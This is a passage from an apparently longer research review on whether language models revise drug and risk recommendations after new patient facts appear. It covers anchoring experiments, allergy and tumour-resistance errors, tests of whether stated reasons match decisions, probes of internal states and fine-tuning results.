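The model made each later estimate twice, once with only the measurements and once with its own previous assessment as well. The assessment contained its earlier estimate and the evidence for and against, and the model was instructed to keep or revise it. For the main model, Qwen3-8B, seeing the previous assessment raised the error in 46.2% of the later snapshots, lowered it in 30.3% and made no difference in the rest. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points.

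An ideal reader would have had little use for the earlier assessment, because the new summary still included the measurements behind it. Each summary covered the preceding 24 hours, and every snapshot was taken within 24 hours of admission.

But the extra error doesn't prove that Qwen clung to its old view. With the previous assessment in front of it, its estimates were 9.5 points higher on average. Fewer than half of the snapshots came within a day of ventilation, so any general rise would do more harm than good. If the rise was the same for all patients, and π is the share of snapshots that came within a day of ventilation, the average error would grow by

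9.5 × (1 − 2π)

This equals 3.6 points when π is about 31%, which is plausible for these patients. A general upward drift could therefore explain the whole increase.

Zeng and Zhang got nearly the same result when they asked about vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. They also ran the ventilation test on seven other open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average error rose in all eight models, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. It rose most in Qwen3-8B, so that model's figures overstate the typical effect. Larger models were not reliably less affected. Old assessments increased the error less in the larger Qwen and Mistral models than in the smaller ones, but slightly more in the larger MedGemma.

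### Changing the evidence and the old estimate separately

In real patients, the evidence and the old estimate change together. Zeng and Zhang separated them in two experiments with Qwen3-8B.

In the first, they kept the previous assessment fixed and invented new measurements. The last two columns of the table give the average change in estimated risk, in percentage points.

| Size of change | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen supply | Rise after worsening | Fall after improvement |
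|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 L/min | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 L/min | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 L/min | 45.2 | 25.6 |

Qwen clearly responded to new facts. It raised its estimate in at least 97% of the worsening cases and lowered it in at least 87% of the improving ones. When the new message just repeated the old measurements, the estimate moved by only 0.7 points on average.

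The rises are larger than the falls, but an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points and fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room left on the scale:

corrected difference = rise ÷ (100 − old estimate) − fall ÷ old estimate

If the old estimate is 30%, a rise of 45 points covers 64% of the distance to 100%, and a fall of 25 points covers 83% of the distance to 0%. The corrected difference is therefore −0.19, even though the rise is larger in points. Averaged over all cases, the corrected difference was −0.03 for subtle changes, 0.06 for moderate ones and 0.16 for strong ones. So Qwen's estimates still moved more after bad news than after good news when the change was strong, much as the models in MedPIC-Bench applied new warnings more readily than they withdrew old ones.

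The 0.16 comes largely from the cases with the lowest old estimates, though, where the figure was 0.32. In the other three groups it was between 0.04 and 0.07. When the old estimate is 5%, a difference of one or two points in the fall changes the corrected figure a lot. Equal changes in the measurements also don't always deserve equal revisions. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 97% can lose seven points but gain only three, and a drop from 95% to 88% should worry a doctor more than a rise to 100% should reassure one.

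The second experiment kept the measurements fixed and changed only the old estimate. Zeng and Zhang set it to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, left the reasons blank, and presented it as the model's own, although the model had not made it. Raising the number from 10% to 90% moved the new estimate by 26.2 points. The average error was 58.8 points when the supplied number was far from the patient's actual outcome, compared with 32.6 when it was close. Because nothing else in the prompt differed, this is much better evidence of dependence on an earlier answer than the comparison in real patients.

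### Prompts and an evidence check

Zeng and Zhang tried two prompts to reduce this dependence. The first told Qwen to assess the current measurements before considering the old estimate. The second warned that the old estimate might be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the pull towards the old estimate by less than 1.5 points. The first prompt made no measurable difference to the error, and the second increased it by 0.4 points.

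Their other remedy is a program outside the model. It counts how many of seven measurements, such as oxygen saturation and blood acidity, clearly worsened and subtracts the number that clearly improved. The program accepts the estimate made with the old assessment only if it differs from a fresh estimate, made without that assessment, in the direction that the measurements support. Otherwise it uses the fresh estimate.

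When the program required a net change of at least two measurements, the harmful share among revisions that affected accuracy fell from 60.4% to 46.9%. But the program then accepted only 5.6% of the estimates made with the old assessment, and the average error was still no lower than with fresh estimates alone. For this task, it would be simpler never to show the model its old assessment. In a conversation, the equivalent would be to start a new session with the patient's whole history, including the new fact but not the earlier recommendation.

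It's hard to say how far this applies to prescribing. Qwen could barely predict ventilation. Given one snapshot taken within a day of ventilation and one that was not, it would rate the first as riskier about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that predicts this poorly may rely more heavily on a number in its prompt. Qwen also answered without writing out any reasoning, and the study included no large commercial model. Finally, a risk estimate can shift by a few points, whereas a model either recommends amoxicillin-clavulanate or doesn't.

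### Diagnoses that models revise as facts arrive

Stronger models look better in a diagnosis test from April 2026. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and revealed them one at a time. In one version, 11 models saw the question at the start and could wait, answer at any point and revise the answer later. In the other, the same pieces arrived in the same order but the question came last, so the models had not already given an answer.

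The table covers the 600 cases from MedQA and the six models that nearly always gave an answer. The last column is the share of wrong first answers that the model had corrected by the end. All figures are percentages.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Right when the question came last | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 85 |
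| o4-mini | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 80 |
| Med42-70B | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 56 |
| Med42-8B | 38.7 | 48.9 | 62.5 | 32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1 | 29.4 | 39.0 | 26 |

The third and fourth columns show how giving an early answer affected each model's score. The scores of the three OpenAI models at the top barely fell, and GPT-OSS-20B's rose slightly. The other three models lost 10 to 14 points. One of them, Med42-70B, is a large model with medical training, so neither size nor medical training was enough to prevent the loss.

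These cases are easier in one respect than a late contraindication, because the correct diagnosis stays the same throughout and each new fact helps to identify it. The instructions also told the models to wait for enough information, which makes the first answer look provisional. With the pneumonia patient, the first recommendation was right given what the model knew, and a single added sentence makes it wrong.

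### Script concordance tests

Medical schools assess this kind of revision with a *script concordance test*. A doctor reads a case and a hypothesis, then learns a new fact and rates how it changes the hypothesis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For example, a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung and then learns that the patient's abdomen is tender. Examiners compare the doctor's rating with those of experienced physicians.

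*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test, built from 194 real emergency cases. At each step, eight models were given a new fact, rated its effect on several possible diagnoses and ranked the diagnoses. Two physicians rated the same steps, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so a model that differs from the reference answer by one point may be no worse than a physician.

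The models' ratings agreed moderately well with the physicians' consensus, with weighted kappas from 0.54 for Phi-4 to 0.69 for o4-mini. The two physicians' final rankings of diagnoses had a correlation of 0.77, and the models' rankings had correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 with the consensus. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

When the models were also given a physician's explanation of each new fact, their kappas rose to between 0.72 and 0.81. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models may have the medical knowledge but struggle to structure and update their beliefs. However, in one explanation the physician calls a diagnosis the "least likely", which reveals much of the answer. The researchers also attribute falling accuracy over successive steps to errors carried forward. But seven of the eight models named the right diagnosis more often after working through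 the steps than when they received all the evidence at once, so the stepwise format can't have done much harm overall.

Mehandru and colleagues describe an earlier script concordance test with 750 questions, on which four leading models consistently scored below expert clinicians. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adds that even models trained to reason scored much lower on such questions than on multiple-choice exams, and that their ratings were systematically overconfident.

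The format would suit relative contraindications, where competent doctors disagree. A question could state that the doctor plans to give levofloxacin, add that the patient tore a tendon last year, and ask how much less suitable the drug has become. The format is less useful for cases like penicillin after anaphylaxis, because almost any model would answer −2 and the rating wouldn't show whether the model then prescribed something else.

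### Whether models anchor more than physicians

*Anchoring* means relying too much on early information and adjusting too little to later information. Doctors do it too. The interview *Cognitive Biases Can Influence Doctors’ Decisions* describes a study of emergency patients who all had heart failure. When the check-in note gave heart failure as a reason for the visit, doctors tested more often for a heart failure flare-up and less often for another, deadly condition.

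The few direct comparisons suggest that models anchor more than physicians do. Zeng and Zhang cite a forced-choice study by Sheppert and colleagues (2026) that found more diagnostic anchoring in language models than in physicians. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a similar result for several cognitive biases, but it tested GPT-4, a model from 2023.

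In a September 2026 study, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues gave six newer models and three clinicians conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. At five points in each conversation, they could rate the urgency from 1 to 5 or wait for more information. The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models. On 50 simulated conversations, the clinicians' agreement with the reference ratings (weighted kappa) was between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.30, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.22.

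In separate runs, the researchers made the models give a rating at every point. Deleting the opening exchange, in which the patient describes the main complaint, changed the models' agreement with the reference ratings, but deleting later parts of the conversation hardly did. The same models had reached agreement of 0.59 to 0.70 when they received the complete record as structured data, so they could judge urgency reasonably well in that format. They also rated most patients 2 or 3, and rarely using the rest of the scale would lower their agreement regardless of the order of the facts.

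Srirag and colleagues found that the model gives too little weight to facts that come later in a conversation. That would be dangerous for a patient who mentions an allergy late, even if the model had not yet recommended a drug. The finding is still not evidence that a model defends its own answer, because in the runs with deletions the model read a longer transcript at each point, without its earlier ratings.

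### A contraindication mentioned after the recommendation

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study in which a model recommends a drug and only then learns that the patient can't take it. The closest is a small experiment in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, July 2026), for which they wrote four conversations that begin with a vague complaint and reveal the danger later. One patient thinks he has food poisoning, then mentions that he takes insulin and skipped a dose. Another has a sore leg, then mentions hormonal contraception and swelling after a long ride, which together suggest a blood clot.

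Hua and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the leg case, that advice included painkillers such as ibuprofen. The models later corrected the patient's own unsafe plan, such as going to sleep or massaging the leg, in 8 of 9 conversations. That is encouraging, but the researchers did not score whether the models withdrew their own earlier advice.

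Errors tend to cluster within a conversation. Munnangi (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, tested five models on 2,437 real exchanges between patients and physicians from an online forum, and found that a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after an earlier wrong answer. But some conversations are harder than others, which would produce the same pattern even if the first error had no effect on the next.

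An experiment on late contraindications would need several versions of each case:

| Version | What happens | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | One message describes the pneumonia and the anaphylaxis and asks for a drug | Whether the model uses the allergy |
| Question last | The pneumonia comes first, the anaphylaxis second and the question third | The effect of spreading the facts over several messages |
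| Late disclosure | The model recommends a drug for the pneumonia, then learns of the anaphylaxis | The effect of having already answered |
| Irrelevant news | The model recommends a drug, then learns of an old ankle sprain | Whether the model switches after any new fact |
| Allergy withdrawn | The model recommends a drug for a patient with a recorded allergy, then learns that the record was wrong | Whether the model returns to the better drug |

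The tester should compare the first three versions only for cases where the model itself first recommended the drug that the new fact rules out. If the tester wrote that recommendation and attributed it to the model, the result could reflect deference to the text in the prompt.

Suppose 100 cases qualify. The model chooses the banned penicillin in 10 of them when it is given everything at once, in 12 when the question comes last, and in 18 after late disclosure. Having already answered would then account for 6 of the 18 errors. If 8 cases went wrong only after late disclosure and 2 only when the question came last, McNemar's test would give 36 ÷ 10 = 3.6, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance. With 200 cases and the same proportions, it would give 7.2. A useful test therefore needs a few hundred cases, and more if the effect is smaller.

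The rubric of *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, lets a judge fault a recommendation only on the basis of facts from earlier turns, so the first recommendation of amoxicillin-clavulanate is not an error. But the rubric also penalizes conflicts between earlier and later advice, and in this case the model should contradict its earlier advice. A model that asks about allergies before it names any drug should be counted separately, because it has avoided the problem. This behavior may be easy to encourage. When Hua and colleagues told their models to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice.

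A model that has already recommended the penicillin has to do more than switch to levofloxacin. The woman may have taken the first tablet by the time she mentions her reaction, so the model also has to tell her to stop taking the penicillin and to get emergency help if she has trouble breathing or her face swells.

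## Why models keep a drug that the patient's facts rule out

If a model prescribes amoxicillin-clavulanate to the woman with a penicillin allergy, the answer alone doesn't show why, and the fix depends on the cause. A drug reference would help if the model didn't know that the drug contains a penicillin, while a shorter chart would help if it missed the allergy in a long one. The table gives five possible explanations and what each predicts.

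| Explanation | What a tester should see in her case |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact about the drug | It can't say whether the drug contains a penicillin, and it switches once someone tells it |
| It overlooks the constraint | It knows the drug is a penicillin, and it switches when the allergy appears next to the question |
| It notices the constraint but doesn't let it decide | It writes that the allergy makes the drug dangerous, then prescribes it anyway |
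| It agrees with any proposed treatment | It approves the drug as often for allergic patients as for others, but does better when it has to pick a drug itself |
| The test question is faulty | Doctors reject the reference answer, or the chart contradicts itself |

A single model can make several kinds of error. Someone has to review the chart and the reference answer to find a faulty question. A tester can check the other four predictions, which concern the model's behaviour, by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. Finding out whether a model represents the allergy internally but doesn't use it requires examining the model's internal calculations.

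### Repeating the allergy list

In RxEval, the test built from hospital records, models made many errors by selecting a drug on the patient's allergy list. Chen and colleagues took 137 of these errors, 70 by Gemini 3 Flash and 67 by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked the same questions again with the allergy list copied to the end of the prompt. In 117 cases (85%), the model no longer selected the drug, and the rate was almost the same for both models.

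The copied text named the allergies but not the drugs they rule out. Repeating "heparin" wouldn't help a model that hadn't learned that enoxaparin is a form of heparin, so missing knowledge probably didn't cause most of the 117 errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models failed to attend to the allergy list, which comes early in a prompt that can run to tens of thousands of words.

That is plausible, but a model that had read the list and given it too little weight might also change its answer. Repeating an allergy suggests that it matters, so a model that had dismissed "penicillin (rash)" as minor could reconsider. The researchers also did not run a control with neutral added text, such as a second copy of the patient's home medicines. Because they reran only questions that the models had got wrong, changes in borderline answers could increase the number of correct answers but not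 reduce it.

The experiment counted an error as fixed if the model no longer selected any drug on the allergy list, even if it replaced amoxicillin-clavulanate with another unsuitable drug. It also left out questions that the models had answered correctly, where repeating the allergy list might lead them to reject a suitable drug, such as a cephalosporin for someone who had a mild rash after penicillin years ago.

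A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the model to list the patient's allergies before it chooses a drug. If it lists heparin and still selects enoxaparin, it hasn't overlooked the allergy. Asking separately if enoxaparin is safe for someone with a heparin allergy would then show whether the model can connect the two.

### Asking for the fact on its own

Ashrafi and Daneshjou tested the models' knowledge directly in their study of cancer mutations. In a separate request that didn't ask for treatment advice, they asked each model whether the mutation is associated with resistance to the drug. The model could answer yes, no or unknown. According to the database, the correct answer was yes in all 312 cases. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the share of each model's mistaken approvals that came from cases where it had answered yes.

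| Model | Answered yes | Drug approved after "yes" | Drug approved after "unknown" | Share of approvals after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (302 cases) | 75% | 8% | 31% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 9% | 33% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 24% | 13% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 33% | 33% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 43% | 37% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 61% | 35% | 82% |
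| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 78% | 21% | 96% |

For GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Opus 5, about 70% of mistaken approvals came from cases where the model had not stated the resistance when asked. Their main problem therefore seems to be that they don't know about the mutation or disagree with the database. When they do state the resistance, they usually act on it. In Claude Opus 5, the difference between the "yes" and "unknown" cases remained when the researchers compared only cases with equally strong evidence.

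GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may only appear to know the fact and ignore it. The researchers asked the question only about resistance cases, so a model that answered yes to everything would appear to know every mutation and would also approve every drug. GPT-4o-mini comes fairly close to this, with 88% yes answers and 72% approvals. Asking the same question about the controls, where the mutation makes the tumour respond, would show whether its yes answers reflect knowledge.

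In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tested six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on statements of medical fact, with each true statement paired with a false one. The models judged about 92% of these statements correctly, but they got only 25% of the main reasoning questions right, and 4% of those that required combining a drug, its dose and facts about the patient.

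One of their examples is a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The true statement is that this dose is contraindicated because her kidney function is below 30, which raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the main question, the model must decide whether her description supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The reference answer is "contradicts".

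A doctor who would never prescribe that dose might still disagree. Metformin would probably lower her blood sugar even though it is unsafe for her, so the claim is partly true. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, so a score of 4% means the models consistently read such questions differently from the researchers. The models may be failing to apply the contraindication, or they may be reasonably distinguishing a drug that doesn't work from one that is dangerous. With only ten questions of each type, a few debatable ones could change the result considerably.

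### When the question is at fault

Faulty questions seem to explain a larger share of the errors in strong models than in weak ones. In the 41 resistance cases that OncoKB confirms, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-4.1 approved hardly any of the drugs, but Ashrafi and Daneshjou found that GPT-4o still approved 41% and GPT-4o-mini 46%. But the confirmed cases may also be better known, in which case missing knowledge would produce much the same pattern.

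*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) breaks errors down in more detail. It introduced VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model translates the chart and the trial's entry rules into logical formulas, and a separate program uses them to reach a decision. On a benchmark of 363 pairs of patients and trials, the version with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the reference answer 59 times. The researchers traced each disagreement and attributed only 10 to a misreading of the text. Another 31 arose because the chart lacked some information, which the benchmark and VERDICT handled differently, and in 14 the benchmark used a looser standard than the trial's own rules. The researchers were judging their own system and may have been generous, but their analysis shows how much a raw error rate can depend on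 the answer key.

Some of Turk's edited cancer charts contradicted themselves, so a model may have been right to keep the original treatment in those cases. In the NHS medication reviews, by contrast, a clinician judged each answer, and failures to use the patient's context outnumbered factual errors, although the ratio depended on how the errors were categorized.

### Supplying the evidence

If a model approves a drug because it doesn't know about the resistance, telling it should help. Ashrafi and Daneshjou added the database's statement about the mutation to each case, presented as retrieved literature. Strong recommendations of resisted drugs fell from as high as 22.8% to between 0.3 and 3.5% in the seven models. All approvals, including the weaker answer "consider", fell to between 6.1 and 23.1%. When the statement supported a suitable drug, six of the seven models approved that drug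 more often than before, so the models had not simply become more cautious.

The supplied statement is close to an answer key, so the experiment gives an upper limit on what a search tool could achieve with perfect results. It also can't show that the models lacked the fact, because a model that knew about the resistance but hadn't considered it would improve too.

To test whether the statement's content mattered, the researchers replaced it with a statement about a different mutation, in the same gene, that makes tumours respond to treatment. With no added text, GPT-4o approved 54% of the drugs the tumours resisted. It approved 45% with the irrelevant statement and 18% with the correct one, so most of its improvement came from the content. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved more drugs with the irrelevant statement (53%) than without it (45%), so it seems to have applied evidence about the wrong mutation.

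By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistaken approvals fell from 30% to 4.5% with the irrelevant statement and to 6% with the correct one. It was also one of the two models in RxEval's allergy experiment, so some of the allergy errors it corrected there might have disappeared after any addition to the prompt.

### Telling a model what it has concluded

The same study also tried a reminder that contained no new medical evidence. The prompt quoted the model's earlier answer about resistance after the words "You concluded", then asked again whether the drug was suitable. It ended with an instruction that any departure from that conclusion should reflect the evidence for the specific mutation.

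Ashrafi and Daneshjou added two controls. In one, they gave the model the closing instruction but no conclusion. In the other, they falsely told it that it had concluded there was no resistance. Each request started a new conversation, so the model could not check what it had said before. The table gives the percentage of drugs the model approved, counting only the cases in which it had answered yes.

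| Model | Original prompt | Instruction only | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9.1 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 84.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 2.4 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.3 | 80.4 | 0.0 | 94.6 |

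Quoting a false conclusion (last column) moved most models toward the wrong answer as readily as quoting the true one moved them toward the right answer. This undermines the explanation that the models had the right knowledge and only needed a reminder to use it. The instruction lowered approvals by only 0.9 points on average, whereas quoting the true conclusion without the instruction lowered them by 35.3 points. Claude Opus 5 and o4-mini were the hardest to mislead, and the rise in approvals for Claude Opus 5 could be due to chance.

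The results still help locate the failure. When the prompt contains a conclusion about resistance, most models' recommendations agree with it, so these models have no general difficulty acting on such a conclusion. In the original version, they had to fill in a short form with no room for written reasoning, and may have approved the drug without considering resistance. If so, requiring the model to answer the factual question first, in the same reply, should help. The published experiments don't include that version.

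It is also unclear why the models relied on the quoted conclusion. They may tend to stay consistent with themselves or to accept any confident sentence in the prompt. Attributing the same sentence to a colleague would help distinguish the two. A general tendency to agree could also contribute, since the models that approved the most drugs after the false conclusion were mostly those that had approved the most to begin with. Seven models are too few to separate these tendencies.

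Whatever the reason, this is a risk for software that passes one model's summary to another. After the false conclusion, GPT-4.1's *strong* recommendations of resisted drugs rose from 6% to 56%. One wrong line in a summary, such as "no relevant allergies", could have a similar effect on a prescription.

### Whether the stated reasons control the answer

In MedPIC-Bench, most explanations for wrong deactivation answers mentioned the fact that had changed, which suggests that the models detected it but didn't base their answers on it. But this inference assumes that the explanations reflect how the models reached their answers. VERDICT tested that assumption for trial eligibility.

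The researchers took cases where a model had rejected a patient and given its reasons. A second model edited the chart so that those reasons no longer applied, and a third model checked that the edit was realistic and added no new reason to reject the patient. The original model then judged the edited chart. For example, if a man was rejected only because of low kidney function, he should qualify once the chart shows normal kidney function. The last column adjusts the results for errors that a clinician found in a sample of the edits.

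| System | Valid edits | Rejection reversed | After clinician's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1 | 866 | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| TrialGPT, GPT-4.1 | 599 | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 | 602 | 59.5% | 67.3% |
| Prompt that asks for all necessary changes, GPT-4.1 | 807 | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| Standard matching prompt, GPT-4.1 | 464 | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| ZSPM, GPT-4.1 | 417 | 26.6% | 24.1% |
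| VERDICT | 388 | 84.3% | 80.9% |

Most of the ordinary language-model systems reversed between 48.9 and 65.0% of their rejections. ZSPM, an earlier published method, reversed far fewer. VERDICT's decisions follow logically from its formal reasons, so it should reverse every rejection if the editing and the second reading of the chart are perfect. It reversed only 84%, which suggests that part of the shortfall in the other systems comes from the test itself. This comparison is uncertain, though, because the clinician accepted just 7 of the 15 VERDICT edits in the sample.

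A model can also fail the test because the reason it gave was accurate but incomplete. Suppose it rejects a patient for poor kidney function and doesn't mention that he also takes a forbidden medicine. If his kidneys recover, the model should still reject him because of the medicine. That wouldn't show that his kidney function was irrelevant to the original decision. The prompt that asked for every necessary change was meant to prevent such omissions, but it raised GPT-4.1's rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

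The experiment shows that the reason a model gives for an answer does not reliably predict what would change that answer. It covers only changes from ineligible to eligible, which resemble the removal of a drug warning. A model that keeps rejecting a patient after the cause of his ineligibility is removed may still change a drug appropriately when a patient has a new allergy.

### Whether models can change a case to fit another answer

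In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) had six models each answer 150 MedQA exam questions. For each question, the model then had to rewrite the case with the smallest realistic change that would make a different, specified option correct, and answer the new version.

In one successful attempt, the question asked for the first dose of heparin for a 50 kg man. MedGemma 27B changed his weight to 100 kg, which doubled the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units and matched the specified option. In a failed attempt, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a 24-year-old patient with an inflamed bowel from male to female, but the answer stayed the same.

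Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma 27B succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, and the other five models in 10.0 to 25.3%. A version of DeepSeek R1 had the lowest rate even though it answered 82% of the original questions correctly. In 385 of the failures, the edit didn't change the model's answer. In another 175, the model reached the specified answer but changed more of the case than necessary.

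These figures probably understate how often a model can find a small change that alters its answer. The target was the first option that differed from the model's own, and in many exam questions no small edit would make that option correct. For the man with the inflamed bowel, the target was a finding that may require changing the disease, not just one detail. GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test, judged the plausibility of most edits, and no clinician checked them. The test therefore shows that exam accuracy and this kind of editing are different skills, but it is weak evidence about whether a model understands its own decisions.

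A version for prescribing could be much simpler. A tester would ask the model which new fact about the woman with pneumonia would make it stop recommending amoxicillin-clavulanate, add that fact to her chart in a new conversation, and ask for a prescription. If the model named a penicillin allergy but still prescribed the drug when the allergy was in her chart, its account of its own behaviour would be wrong on an important point.

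### Evidence from inside the model

These experiments cannot show whether a model represents a danger internally when it gives an unsafe answer. Researchers can look for such a representation with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes as it reads. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used one on Qwen 2.5 7B with 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a drug unsuitable for a patient with failing kidneys.

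Qwen's written answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Given one hazardous and one harmless case, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. These percentages measure different things, so the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues describe between them has no clear meaning. They interpret the results as near-perfect internal knowledge that the model fails to act on.

The probe may also have learned something other than medicine. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that recognised only the source of the text, and guessed when both cases had the same source, would rank the pairs correctly with a probability of

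0.917 × 0.734 + ½ × (0.917 × 0.266 + 0.083 × 0.734), or about 83%

The probe did better than that, so it picked up more than the source, though not necessarily anything medical. Much of its success may come from features of the wording, because it already reached 95.4% at the third of Qwen's 28 layers, where the model has done little processing. The 45% could also be too low, because the researchers looked for words that signal urgency and might have counted an answer that calmly advised against a drug as a miss.

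They also tried to correct the errors by altering Qwen's internal state. They calculated the average difference in that state between hazards Qwen had caught and hazards it had missed, then pushed the state in that direction. At the strongest setting, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of 65 correct answers. At a weaker setting it corrected 5, fewer than the 7 corrected by a push in a random direction. The direction only partly overlapped with the difference between hazardous and harmless cases, so the poor result doesn't show whether Qwen uses the information that the probe found.

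Two other papers also give reason for caution about probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for correct medical answers became much less accurate on other sets of exam questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they lost 0.12 on one set and 0.21 on another. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to study how models represent groups of drugs, such as those that activate a receptor and those that block it. This could help locate knowledge about a drug, but not explain how a patient's allergy affects the choice of drug.

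The behavioural results support statements such as "GPT-4o approves a drug after stating that the tumour resists it", but they don't establish that GPT-4o represents the resistance when it recommends the drug. To test that, researchers would need base and changed cases that differ only in the constraint, so that a probe could not rely on the source or style of the text. They could then copy the model's internal state for the words "anaphylaxis after penicillin" from the changed case into the same position in the base case, where the chart mentions a harmless event instead. If the model switched from amoxicillin-clavulanate to levofloxacin, that state would be part of the cause. Repeating the procedure in cases where the model keeps the penicillin would show whether the allergy influences the choice at all, and at which layer that influence fades.

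## Training and external checks

Changing the prompt removes only some of these errors. Repeating the allergy list corrected most of the sampled allergy errors in two Gemini models, but warning Qwen that its earlier estimate might be wrong barely reduced that estimate's influence. Developers can also train the model further or have separate software check what it prescribes. How well each remedy works is evidence about the cause of the errors. If a model improves after practising decisions but not after studying the facts behind them, missing facts were probably not its main problem.

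### The same facts as questions or as decisions

In *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, Cho and colleagues tried this with *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples. They trained one copy of Qwen-3-8B on questions that test recall of facts about diseases and drugs, and another on treatment decisions like those in ClinPivot. Both training sets came from the same source data. All figures in the table are percentages.

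| Training of Qwen-3-8B | ClinPivot | MedQA | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.48 | 90.13 | 74.60 |
| Recall questions | 61.07 | 92.12 | 71.35 |
| Decisions | 70.90 | 95.65 | 66.72 |
| Decisions plus general examples | 70.12 | 95.21 | 72.91 |

Recall training did not help on ClinPivot. The 1.4-point drop is small enough to be chance variation between training runs, but the 8.4-point gain from decision training is too large to be explained that way. The smaller Qwen-3-4B's score rose from 60.92% to 62.13% with recall training and to 65.74% with decision training.

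The two sets of examples may not have covered the same facts. The recall questions came from written descriptions of diseases and drugs, while the decision cases also drew on the database's links, including contraindications and interactions. The second model may therefore have learned more contraindications, rather than just practised using facts it already had. A fairer comparison would turn every link behind a decision case into a recall question, such as whether levofloxacin is contraindicated in myasthenia gravis.

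It is also unclear whether the model learned a general skill or only patterns specific to ClinPivot. After training, this small model outscored all six large models that Cho and colleagues tested, including the best, OpenAI's o1, which reached 69.32%. But the same program generated the training and test cases, so part of the gain could come from learning which drugs the program tends to count as correct, which would not help a patient.

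The 5.5-point rise on MedQA's exam questions suggests a more general improvement, but it could also come from the limit of 256 tokens per answer. That limit may have cut off some of the untrained model's answers, and training on short answers would fix that on any multiple-choice test.

The researchers did not run a different test of constraints, which would be a better check. MedPIC-Bench would be suitable because it includes cases in which a warning stops applying. In ClinPivot, 88% of the cases rule out a drug and none lifts an earlier restriction, so a model could learn to reject whatever drug the new sentence counts against. The paper also reports that the avoidance rate rose from 41% to 62%, but the 41% figure is hard to reconcile with the accuracy, as explained earlier.

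Decision training lowered the model's score for following instructions by 7.9 points and its score on school maths problems from 58.8% to 50.5%. The researchers then mixed in an equal number of general examples, which recovered 6.2 of the 7.9 points lost on following instructions and lowered the ClinPivot score by only 0.8 points. In a hospital, a model that chooses drugs slightly better but ignores an instruction to use the local formulary could be worse overall.

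### Training on guidelines turned into programs

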